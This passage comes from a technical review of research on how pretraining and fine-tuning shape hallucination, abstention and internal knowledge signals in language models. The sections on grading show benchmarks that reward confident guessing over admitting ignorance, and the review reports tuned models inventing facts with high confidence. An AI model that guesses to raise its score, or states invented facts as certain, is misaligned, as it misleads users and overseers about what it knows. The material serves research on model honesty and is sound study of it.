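It is unclear how much this matters for larger models. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon, pretrained on 22 trillion tokens, is also above 3,000. These experiments don't test whether the decline depends on this ratio, but if it does, recent models are well within the range where it could appear.

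None of the tests checks for factual errors in free text. For instruction following, a judge model picks the better of two replies. Most of the other tests are multiple choice, and a few, such as the one on school science, depend on factual knowledge. The closest thing to a hallucination test is POPE, which measures how well a model can tell whether an object appears in an image. Its score is included only in an average of five vision scores, which did not fall with longer pretraining. Overtraining might therefore make a tuned model lose facts and invent replacements, but it could equally make the model refuse more often or reason less well.

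### From repetition to invention

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) looks directly at what models do when they run out of facts. The researchers wrote 95 questions whose answers are short lists, such as the colours of the Olympic rings, and prompted models to continue a list of 25 items. The rings have only five colours, so even a model that knows them all has 20 places left to fill. The researchers labelled each item as correct, repeated or invented.

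The Pythia family is well suited to this because its developers trained models of eight sizes on the same data and published 154 checkpoints of each. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter model mostly repeated itself. With more training, it repeated itself less and gave more correct items, but also more invented ones. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia and OLMo models showed similar trends. So K rose with longer training, but the model also became more likely to make false statements when it lacked the correct answer.

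Whether this counts as more hallucination depends on the metric. The number of false claims rises, but the share of distinct claims that are correct could rise or fall. The early checkpoints weren't more honest, because writing "blue" 20 times isn't declining to answer, although a user would spot that failure at once.

Asking for 25 items pressures a model to keep listing, so Ivgi and colleagues also removed the number from the prompt. Larger Pythia models still gave more false items per list than smaller ones (6.2 compared with 2.9), but fewer repetitions (9.7 compared with 16.4). Models with fewer than a billion parameters invented about 15% of their items when asked about people who don't exist, compared with more than 30% for larger models, and no Pythia model abstained.

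Instruction tuning, like longer pretraining, generally made models repeat less and invent more. The shift was stronger in OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 than in Dolly, a less heavily fine-tuned version of Pythia. Llama 3 70B was an exception, because its tuned version often ended the list early or changed the subject. It gave fewer items of every kind than the base version, but roughly the same share of them were false. Nearly all the tuned models invented more when told to list only facts they were sure of.

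These are released tuned models, each built from a finished base model, so the results don't show whether the same instruction data would make a base model invent more if it had been pretrained for longer. This would be fairly easy to test by tuning successive checkpoints, as Springer and colleagues did, and then giving them these list questions.

Checkpoints of another model, Baichuan 2 7B, show that factual errors don't always fall as knowledge increases. *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 checkpoints, covering 0.2 trillion to 2.4 trillion tokens of pretraining. GPT-4 judged the claims in each answer from its own knowledge. Scores on general benchmarks rose with training. Hallucination rates fell overall for biomedicine, science and general knowledge, but rose for finance and education. The rates also fluctuated a lot between checkpoints. Some of this is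 probably noise, because with about 200 questions per subject, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points.

### How often a fact appears

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), by Kandpal and colleagues, gave early evidence that how often a fact appears in a real corpus affects K. They counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. Models were more accurate when there were more such documents, and retraining a model without them lowered its accuracy.

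Li and colleagues measured false claims instead. They took the 5,000 entities that appear most often in Wikipedia, sorted them into ten groups by frequency, and asked ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat 7B to introduce about 100 from each. Both models hallucinated least on the most frequent group, which accounts for more than 85% of all appearances. Hallucination rates rose in steps and were relatively high for most of the other groups. Wikipedia is only a stand-in for the models' actual corpora, and both models had already been post-trained. The higher rates for rarer entities could reflect missing facts, a failure to decline to answer when facts are missing, or both.

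In a newer experiment, *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) controlled frequency inside a realistic run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens of mostly web text and added passages about fictional entities. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the facts in those passages and adjusted how often the passages would appear next. This kept the model's knowledge close to a planned curve, and by the end the model answered 25% of questions about the entities correctly. The passages made up 26 million tokens, or about one token in 8,000.

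In the same run, Bordt and Pawelczyk also inserted benchmark questions with their correct answers. The model's score rose by about one percentage point on questions that appeared four times and by 19 points on those that appeared 144 times. The model forgot much of this material as training continued, so its chance of retaining a fact depends on when the fact appears as well as how often. This agrees with what Zucchet and colleagues found about the order of training data in their experiments with invented biographies.

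Bordt and Pawelczyk did not fine-tune the model on instructions, so their results concern only what the base model knows. Researchers studying fine-tuning could still use their method to give two otherwise similar base models different sets of known facts, which a proper test of the mismatch hypothesis requires.

### Scientific text and web text

Pretraining on a specialized corpus might reduce hallucination in that subject. To test this, Li and colleagues compared three base models with different corpora. Galactica's is mostly scientific text, Falcon's is mostly web pages, and GPT-NeoX's is more varied. The table shows the average percentage of false claims in an answer.

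| Model | Biomedicine | Science | Finance | Education | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 20.3 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 22.8 | 28.9 |
| Galactica 30B | 16.5 | 11.2 | 23.2 | 18.1 | 25.3 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 22.3 | 14.3 | 23.4 | 23.8 | 29.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that specialized data can greatly reduce hallucination in specific subjects, but the evidence is mixed. Galactica did better than Falcon on biomedicine and much worse on finance, as expected from its corpus. But it was no better on science, and it did better on general knowledge, where scientific papers should help less. GPT-NeoX did worst in every subject, but it is also the smallest of the three models, so its size could explain its results just as well as its corpus.

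The scores also reflect both knowledge and caution, which this comparison doesn't separate. Li and colleagues did not fine-tune the three models on the same instruction data, so we don't know whether Galactica's advantage in biomedicine would remain after fine-tuning.

### A corpus with the instructions built in

Developers can go further and use a fully synthetic corpus. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that language models generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Most of it consists of questions, reasoning and answers. Models trained on it receive their instruction training during pretraining instead of in a separate fine-tuning stage, so there is no untuned base model to compare them with.

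The researchers trained two control models on ordinary text, with the same architecture, tokenizer and number of training steps. They then fine-tuned the controls on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 multiple-choice questions. All three models have 600 million parameters.

| Pretraining text | Later fine-tuning | Multiple choice (22 tests) | Open questions (8 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Yes | 26.1% | 10.2% |
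| Educational PDFs | Yes | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| SYNTH | No | 42.2% | 24.3% |

The multiple-choice gap is hard to interpret. Both controls scored about as well as random guessing among four options, so they may not have learned to pick an answer. They trained on about 100 million tokens of instructions and answers, while nearly all of the SYNTH model's 158 billion training tokens were of this kind.

The open-ended questions are more informative. The first control was trained on English Wikipedia about 17 times over, so its corpus should have included nearly all the facts behind SYNTH, along with many others. It still gave less than half as many correct answers as the model trained on SYNTH. This resembles the invented-biography results, where facts were much easier to retrieve after training on varied text, but here the synthetic text may also contain knowledge from the larger models that helped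 generate it. The scores count only correct answers, so they don't show how often each model answered falsely and how often it declined.

SYNTH is also designed to affect R. In 20% of its questions, the premise is false or absurd, the meaning is unclear or the answer is unavailable, and the model learns to refuse, correct the user or hedge. The researchers tested this on a larger SYNTH model, a mixture of experts that uses about 1 billion parameters per token. They asked it about 500 Wikipedia subjects from the articles behind SYNTH and 600 from other articles, and compared it with OLMoE, a model of similar active size trained on web text. Accuracy here is the share of claims that the article supports, excluding claims it doesn't settle and answers in which the model abstained.

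| Model | SYNTH subjects: abstained | SYNTH subjects: accuracy | Other subjects: abstained | Other subjects: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH model | 19.8% | 81.8% | 66.8% | 61.7% |
| OLMoE | 0.8% | 82.7% | 7.2% | 81.1% |

The SYNTH model abstained far more often on subjects outside its corpus than on subjects in it, so its refusals track its knowledge, though imperfectly. It declined a fifth of the subjects in its corpus, and when it answered about other subjects, 38% of its checkable claims were wrong. Abstaining was less warranted for OLMoE, because its 5 trillion tokens of web text covered many of the subjects missing from the SYNTH model's corpus. Comparing the two models therefore mixes a difference in K with a difference in R.

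A better comparison would use the two 600-million-parameter controls, but *It's All Training* doesn't report how often they abstained. It also has no version of SYNTH without the refusals, which are the most likely cause of the caution. Becker and colleagues got a similar effect from a few hundred refusals in ordinary fine-tuning, so a developer may not need to include refusals in pretraining.

Another experiment in the same study more cleanly separates what a model knows from how it behaves. The researchers removed the written reasoning from SYNTH, kept the same questions and answers, and retrained the 600-million-parameter model. Its average score on five tests of factual recall hardly changed, moving from 13.6% to 13.1%. Its score fell from 42.6% to 33.5% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but rose from 38.5% to 42.4% on ConflictQA, which tests reasoning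 from supplied text. These results come from one training run per version.

Microsoft's Phi-4 learned to decline questions mostly after pretraining. Its developers pretrained it on a mixture of synthetic and web text, then taught it to refuse questions it was unlikely to get right. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin and colleagues, 2024), the base model attempted almost every SimpleQA question and was usually wrong, while the finished model declined most of them. The finished model gave far fewer false answers, but also fewer correct ones. In this report's terms, post-training greatly raised R without raising K.

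## Rare facts, abstention and the base model's signals of knowledge

Learning theory gives a reason to expect false answers from base models in general, not just Phi-4's. A model that closely imitates its training text will produce some false statements even if that text contains none.

### Facts the model never saw

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that calibrated models must hallucinate about arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule or pattern can reveal. For example, a model can't work out what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday the way it can work out a new sum from the rules of arithmetic.

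The proof relies on several simplifying assumptions. Each training document is an independent draw from a fixed body of language and contains at most one arbitrary fact, which is always true. Possible false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Given the training corpus, all statements that don't appear in it are equally likely to be true.

The model must also be calibrated, in a sense adapted to text generation. If it produces each of a group of statements with a probability of one in a million, those statements must on average appear in one in a million real documents. New documents regularly contain facts missing from the corpus, so a calibrated model must assign some probability to statements it hasn't seen. It has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

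An old statistical result, the Good-Turing estimate, gives the size of this reserve. The chance that the next fact will be new is roughly the share of facts so far that have appeared exactly once. For 99% of possible training sets, Kalai and Vempala's bound is

hallucination rate ≥ M − (miscalibration) − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n.

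Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the bound to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a fixed set, and the training text gives either that answer or "I don't know". The bound becomes

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N, and E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, δ is the gap between their total probability under the model and their total frequency in real text. Pretraining tends to bring δ close to zero, because otherwise scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss.

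Each person's birthday, for example, has 364 possible wrong answers. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays, covering 20 million people once each and 5 million people 16 times each, so s is 20%. The second term subtracts 0.5 points and the third 1.5 points, so a perfectly calibrated base model will give a false birthday at least 18.0% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep the rate below about 20.1%, so this minimum is close to the lowest rate a calibrated model can achieve. With only 1 million statements and the same s, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the guaranteed minimum drops to 7.7%.

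The 20% in this example is a share of statements. The 20 million people who appear only once make up 80% of the 25 million people in the corpus. The model may still know all their birthdays. Their number is used only to estimate how often a question will concern someone who isn't in the corpus at all. This estimate assumes that users ask about each person as often as the text mentions them, so users who prefer obscure subjects will see more errors.

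The floor therefore depends on the corpus, but copying every document wouldn't lower it. Although every fact would then appear more than once, the model would learn nothing about people missing from the corpus, and the copies would violate the assumption that documents are drawn independently.

Actual error rates can be far above the floor. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong when they appear several times in its corpus. Most journal articles do appear several times, since other papers, indexes and the authors' own pages list them, yet language models are notorious for inventing references. Limited capacity is one possible cause. The experiments on invented biographies suggest another, that a model can store a fact in a form it can't use to answer questions. All of these causes may contribute to the higher error rates that researchers have measured for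 rarer entities.

The bound applies only to factuality. Kalai and Vempala know of no similar argument for faithfulness, since a model could in principle check each statement against the document it was given and leave out those that fail.

### Why a tuned model can escape the bound

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and they support this with examples of systems that avoid it by declining to answer. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does a program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and declines everything else. Both would be very poor at predicting text, which is what pretraining rewards.

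In the birthday example, suppose fine-tuning teaches the model to say "I don't know" about everyone missing from its corpus and to answer as before about everyone else. Its error rate falls to zero. But if the training text always states a birthday when someone asks for one, the tuned model puts 20% of its total probability on replies that never occur in that text. δ therefore rises to 0.2, and the formula's lower bound drops below zero.

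Miscalibration here means only that the model no longer imitates its corpus. The tuned model's answers could still be right as often as its confidence suggests. Kalai and colleagues define a separate standard, behavioural calibration, which a model meets if it answers only when its chance of being right exceeds a stated level.

In practice, post-training doesn't always move a model away from the corpus in a useful way. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala interpret this loss of calibration as a tradeoff for fewer hallucinations. But a model can also become miscalibrated by growing more confident in its errors, as Huang, Li and colleagues found in all five model pairs they tested.

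### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that tuned models guess when they could decline because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

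They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 3 points on average by answering, whereas under ordinary grading it would gain 0.6. The rewards that Kang and colleagues used in their experiments, +2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, correspond to a target of 60%, and their model did learn to abstain.

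The arithmetic is correct, but it is less clear how much of today's hallucination the incentive to guess explains. Kalai and colleagues don't train a model under different grading rules or measure how closely developers optimize for these benchmarks. Some developers also discourage guessing, as Microsoft did with Phi-4. Since the same benchmarks apply to every model, the incentive can't by itself explain why two base models respond differently to the same instruction data.

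### Features for known and unknown names

To decline at the right times, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. A calibrated base model should have one. For example, if it has never seen a person's birthday, it should give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, and fine-tuning could teach it to decline when no answer is much more probable than the others. This may not work reliably in practice, since Zucchet and colleagues' small model gave confident false answers about people missing from its training data.

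Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a sign inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal state into simpler parts. At each layer and token, the state is a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …,

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, or feature, and each a is how active that feature is. Training keeps nearly all the activities at zero, so that only a few features describe any one state. Researchers can then look at which texts activate each feature and guess what it represents.

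Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models about their attributes. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each feature by the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown entities on which it was active. They then ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types, to avoid picking one that recognized only basketball players, for example.

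Some features in the middle layers were active almost exclusively on known names, and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-name feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and the top unknown-name feature to "Michael Joordan". The film title "12 Angry Men" also activates the first feature, and "20 Angry Men" the second. The features also behaved as expected on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

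The autoencoders had been trained on the base models. Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether the features they had found would change the behaviour of the chat models, by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the state at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message:

x_new = x + αd.

Researchers asked the Gemma 2 2B chat model 100 questions about unknown entities. Unmodified, it declined some of them. When they added the unknown-name feature, it declined almost all of them, whatever the type of entity. Preventing the model's layers from writing in the feature's direction greatly reduced refusals, and adding the known-name feature reduced them slightly. For example, the model declined to discuss a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but invented details about him when the researchers added the known-name feature. Adding the unknown-name feature could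 also make the model decline to answer about a famous player.

Part of the mechanism involves attention heads that help the model recall an attribute by copying information from the entity's name to the position where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to a known name, so the feature appears to interfere with recall as well as making the model decline to answer.

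This is good evidence that fine-tuning repurposed something the base model had already learned, though the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the 2-billion-parameter model. The steering was also strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the model's own state at that layer. Steering at that strength can show what a feature can do without showing how much it does in normal use.

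Name recognition is also a crude signal of which facts a model has learned. A model may recognize an actor's name without having learned where he went to school. If recognizing the name turns off refusal, the model will be most likely to invent facts about people whose names it recognizes but about whom it has learned little.

### Probes before and after tuning

Other studies test whether fine-tuning preserves the internal difference between true and false statements. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of base and instruction-tuned models. The probes used the model's hidden state at the last token to distinguish correct answers from hallucinated ones, using existing datasets that provide both for each example. The table gives the AUROC at each model's best layer. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random hallucinated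 example above a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | TruthfulQA: base | TruthfulQA: tuned | HaluEval: base | HaluEval: tuned | FaithDial: base | FaithDial: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.939 | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.970 | 0.951 | 0.953 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.961 | 0.963 | 0.955 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.943 | 0.949 | 0.961 | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.951 |

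Llama's average score over the three datasets is 0.951 before tuning and 0.959 after. Lee and colleagues say that instruction tuning sharpens the signal, but the evidence for this is weak because the differences are small and one goes the other way. Tuning doesn't seem to destroy the signal, either for factual questions or for FaithDial, which concerns faithfulness to a source. Answer length can't explain the scores, because length alone gave AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61.

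But the models only read these answers, and recognizing a false statement is a different task from noticing that one is about to invent something. In a small pilot, the researchers collected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's own answers to 817 TruthfulQA questions, 447 of them correct and 370 hallucinated. They tried to tell these apart using the direction that separates the average states for correct and hallucinated pre-written answers. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than chance. In the base version of the same model, the equivalent direction had reached 0.815 on the pre-written answers. The states for the model's own errors have a different average direction, almost at right angles to the first.

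The direction also changes with the topic. Directions from two different datasets had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.12 (1 would mean identical). Two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories gave 0.85. The hallucination signal is therefore probably several signals, and a high score on one dataset doesn't mean that a model has a general signal for its own errors.

Because Lee and colleagues trained a new probe for each model, their scores could stay high even if fine-tuning had moved the signal. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) directly compared directions in the base and post-trained models. Across several model families, the direction that separates true from false statements was very similar in both, and the direction from one could be used to steer the other. The refusal direction differed between the two, and the base model's version had only a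 limited effect on the post-trained model.

This suggests that a chat model inherits its representation of truth from the base model but acquires much of its refusal behaviour later. That appears to conflict with Ferrando and colleagues' finding that features from a base model control refusal in a chat model. Both can be true if the base model provides the signal that a name is unfamiliar and post-training builds the response to that signal. "Refusal" can also mean declining a dangerous request, and it isn't clear that a model uses the same activation direction for that as for admitting ignorance.

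### A refusal policy that ignores most of the signal

How often a model declines to answer may have little to do with how much knowledge it lacks. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) gave small instruction-tuned models 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and events after the models' supposed knowledge cutoffs.

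Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B got 30% to 32% of the questions right. But on questions about recent events, Llama declined 97.5% of those it didn't answer correctly and Qwen declined only 37%, with Gemma in between. On PopQA, a set of questions about popular and obscure entities, Llama declined 62.9% and Qwen 1.7%.

Qwen answered two-thirds of the obscure questions incorrectly and declined none of them. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about recent events, and they almost always began with "As of my knowledge cutoff". It seems to have learned to decline when a question mentions a recent year, which requires no internal signal of knowledge.

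Kazei also shifted Qwen's internal state just before the model produced its first word, along a direction that separates refusals from wrong answers. The table shows the outcomes for 30 questions of each type, with the size of the shift given relative to the length of the original state vector.

| Original reply | Outcome measured | Pushed away from refusal (1.2×) | No push | Pushed towards refusal (0.9×) |
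|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| Wrong answer | Ends as a refusal | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Refusal | Ends as a refusal | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Gives a wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | Still correct | 93% | 100% | 57% |

Pushing wrong answers towards refusal nearly always produced a refusal's opening words, but the model usually went on to answer anyway. Forcing it to start with those words had about the same effect. Pushing refusals towards answers produced mostly false ones, so the model hadn't been holding back facts that it knew.

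An autoencoder trained on Qwen's base model contained a feature that was active in every refusal. For all 30 wrong answers, adding this feature to the state made the most likely first word one that opens a refusal. This resembles the result for Gemma, but the feature represents the opening phrase of a refusal more than a lack of knowledge, and it was also active in about half the wrong answers. Kazei found no comparable feature for inventing an answer, though the autoencoder captured only half the variation in these states and could have missed one.

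Kazei interprets the Qwen chat model as answering by default and needing a special cue to decline. Earlier research found the reverse in Gemma 2 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refuse by default unless they recognize a name. Llama 3.2 3B, which declined readily, looks more like those two models.

The internal signals differ between families too. On PopQA, a probe of Llama's internal state before it answered predicted correctness 24.9 points better than any classifier using only the text of the question. The margin was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B, so size doesn't explain the difference. Most of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei left out the refusals. A likely reason is that Llama 3's post-training included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and the reports on the other two families describe no such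 stage. But the families also have different base models, so pretraining can't be ruled out as the cause without probing those models or applying the same post-training recipe to each.

### Confident errors about known facts

A model can also give wrong answers about facts it has learned. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) studied such errors in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly six times out of six when the prompt included three worked examples. It then repeated the questions with more natural or slightly distracting prompts. The base models got between 4% and 14% of the known facts wrong. For example, when instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

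The researchers checked whether the models had the knowledge by steering them towards the internal states typical of correct answers. This fixed 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. The difference supports their classification, although most errors of both kinds remained.

The base model affects which known facts a model gets wrong. Among facts that two models both knew, Simhi and colleagues found little overlap between the models' errors, at 0.09 to 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The overlap was 0.29 to 0.47 for the same model under two kinds of prompt. Because the models know these facts, a list of unknown facts, like those used to clean instruction data, won't predict the errors.

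After instruction tuning, such errors came with higher confidence. About 20% of them had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the Mistral base model, and at least 0.9 in the official tuned version. A fixed cut-off that worked for the base model would miss many of the tuned model's errors.

A developer could raise the cut-off, since correct answers also tend to become more confident. For each model, Simhi and colleagues chose the cut-off that best separated correct answers from errors. The table shows the share of Mistral's errors on known facts that still counted as certain. Semantic entropy, the third measure, groups several sampled answers by meaning, and the model counts as certain if most of them agree.

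| Measure of certainty | TriviaQA: base | TriviaQA: tuned | Natural Questions: base | Natural Questions: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 17.6% | 22.4% | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Lead over the second-choice token | 18.1% | 21.8% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 31.2% |

Four of the six figures rise with tuning and two fall by a lot, so tuning doesn't always make confidence useless as a warning. But it clearly changes the scale of confidence, so a developer can't safely reuse the base model's cut-off. The cause of the change is unknown. Researchers have suspected entropy neurons, which control how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, but Du found that they don't account for the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models.

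### From a shared signal to inherited behaviour

A base model's reliable signal of which questions it can answer correctly can reduce hallucination in the chat model only if the tuned model uses that signal to decide whether to answer and applies a sensible threshold.

Either step can fail. Ferrando and colleagues took questions that an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model had answered without declining. A single feature, measured before the answer began, distinguished correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.73, so the model had answered despite an internal signal that partly predicted its errors. When asked directly whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

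Once a model uses its signal of knowledge, the signal's quality affects how many correct answers the model loses by declining questions. Suppose the signal's values follow two bell curves of equal width, one for questions the model can answer and one for questions it can't. With an AUROC of 0.73, a model that declines 80% of the questions it would get wrong must also decline about 49% of those it would get right. With an AUROC of 0.95, it would lose only about 7%. Changing the number of refusals in the fine-tuning data can move the model to any point on this trade-off, but improving the trade-off requires a better signal or better use of the existing one.

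Becker and colleagues' test with real and invented concepts fits this picture. On the bell-curve assumption, Qwen 3 4B's refusal rates for the two kinds of question correspond to an AUROC of 0.70 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.73 after fine-tuning on the rewritten answers. The rewritten answers made the model decline much more often but only slightly improved how well it distinguished real concepts from invented ones. A base model could limit how well any chat model built from it makes this distinction, but the fine-tuning may also have failed to bring out all of the base model's ability to make it.

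To test whether the base model limits how well a fine-tuned model can abstain, researchers could first measure the signal of knowledge in several base models, using questions that the models answer themselves. They would then fine-tune each model on the same questions and answers, but change the answer to "I don't know" for questions that the particular model can't answer, keeping the number of refusals the same for each. If the base model sets the limit, the models with the clearest signals should decline the fewest questions they could have answered, for the same number of false answers avoided. If the models' ranking changes with the instruction data, fine-tuning matters more than the initial signal.

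## What fine-tuning preserves and overwrites in the weights

A chat model can use the facts its base model learned, or the base model's signal of what it knows, only if fine-tuning leaves them intact. Researchers have three main accounts of what fine-tuning does to the weights, and each leads to a different prediction about hallucination.

According to the style-only account, tuning changes only how a model answers, so the tuned model should retain all of the base model's knowledge. According to the elasticity account, the huge pretraining corpus influences the model more than the small tuning dataset does, so a little further training should move the model back towards its base. According to the interference account, learning new facts damages stored facts that the model represents in a similar way, so the damage should depend on which facts are new to the base model and how closely they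 resemble those it already stores.

### The style-only account

The best-known form of this account is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment (roughly, post-training) teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. Zhou and colleagues fully fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated the fine-tuned model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. The workers also tended to prefer its answers to those from the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 Alpaca examples.

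The crowd workers chose the answer they preferred, and the study did not measure hallucination. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that tests like these mostly reward chat style, which needs only cosmetic changes. The hypothesis is also vague, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* points out that its supporters have relied on different kinds of evidence, such as how few examples a model needs and how few parameters have to change. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the superficial part of alignment and found that it explains much of the gain, especially in safety, but not all of it.

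Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) found in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* that what fine-tuning preserves depends on the training method. They tuned Llama 2 and other base models with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, then checked which tokens in each tuned model's answers the base model would also have chosen. After LoRA, the tuned and base models' choices differed mainly near the start of sentences and in words such as "However" and "typically". After full fine-tuning, they differed in all kinds of words throughout the answer. GPT-4 also rated models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples as more factual than models fully tuned on 326,000.

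Human experts marked false or unhelpful phrases in the answers and looked for their source. They traced 87% of the phrases from fully tuned models to the tuning data, compared with 13.9% of those from LoRA models. When asked about the longest and shortest English words, for example, one fully tuned model borrowed from training answers about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how many errors each method caused.

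Even a change of style can cause hallucination. When Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2 7B on the LIMA examples, which have long and detailed answers, the model often began correctly and then invented details to extend its answer. Shortening the training answers made it more factual but less thorough. A base model that knows less about a subject would presumably run out of facts sooner, so training it on the same style could cause more hallucination.

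A newer study, *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), partly supports the account. It compared what probes could read from six base models and their post-trained versions with what the models answered. Probes could tell perfectly or almost perfectly in every model whether statements containing "not" were true. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training fixed this. When models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made their answers worse on average, although probes could still tell the texts apart.

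In both cases, post-training mainly changed how the model turned its internal information into an answer. These changes were in the early layers for authorship and the middle layers for negation, not just in the last layers.

Laubrock added 2,000 labelled authorship judgements about news articles to a model's tuning data. The model improved on newspaper and textbook texts but reversed the labels for chat messages. A probe trained on the base model's representations of news texts made the same mistake, so those representations probably influenced how the tuning generalized. But judging a text in the prompt is different from recalling a fact, so these results can't show whether tuning erases facts.

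### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit to store, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. The length of a compressed text is

Σ −log₂ p(x_t | x_<t),

and the compression rate is this length divided by the original length. Lowering the training loss is the same as compressing the training text better, so the rate shows how closely a model fits each dataset.

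Their theorem concerns a large dataset D1 (pretraining), a small one D2 (alignment) and a still smaller disturbance D3. As D3 grows, the model fits both of the others less well, but unequally:

rate of damage to D2 ≈ k × rate of damage to D1, where k = |D1| / |D2|,

up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further. Olmo 3's pretraining text is about 130 times the size of its post-training data. By this reasoning, further tuning would erode the effects of post-training on the order of 130 times as fast as those of pretraining.

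But the theorem describes a model that compresses all three datasets together. Fine-tuning normally comes after pretraining and includes little or no pretraining text, so its loss does not directly reward the model for continuing to fit that text.

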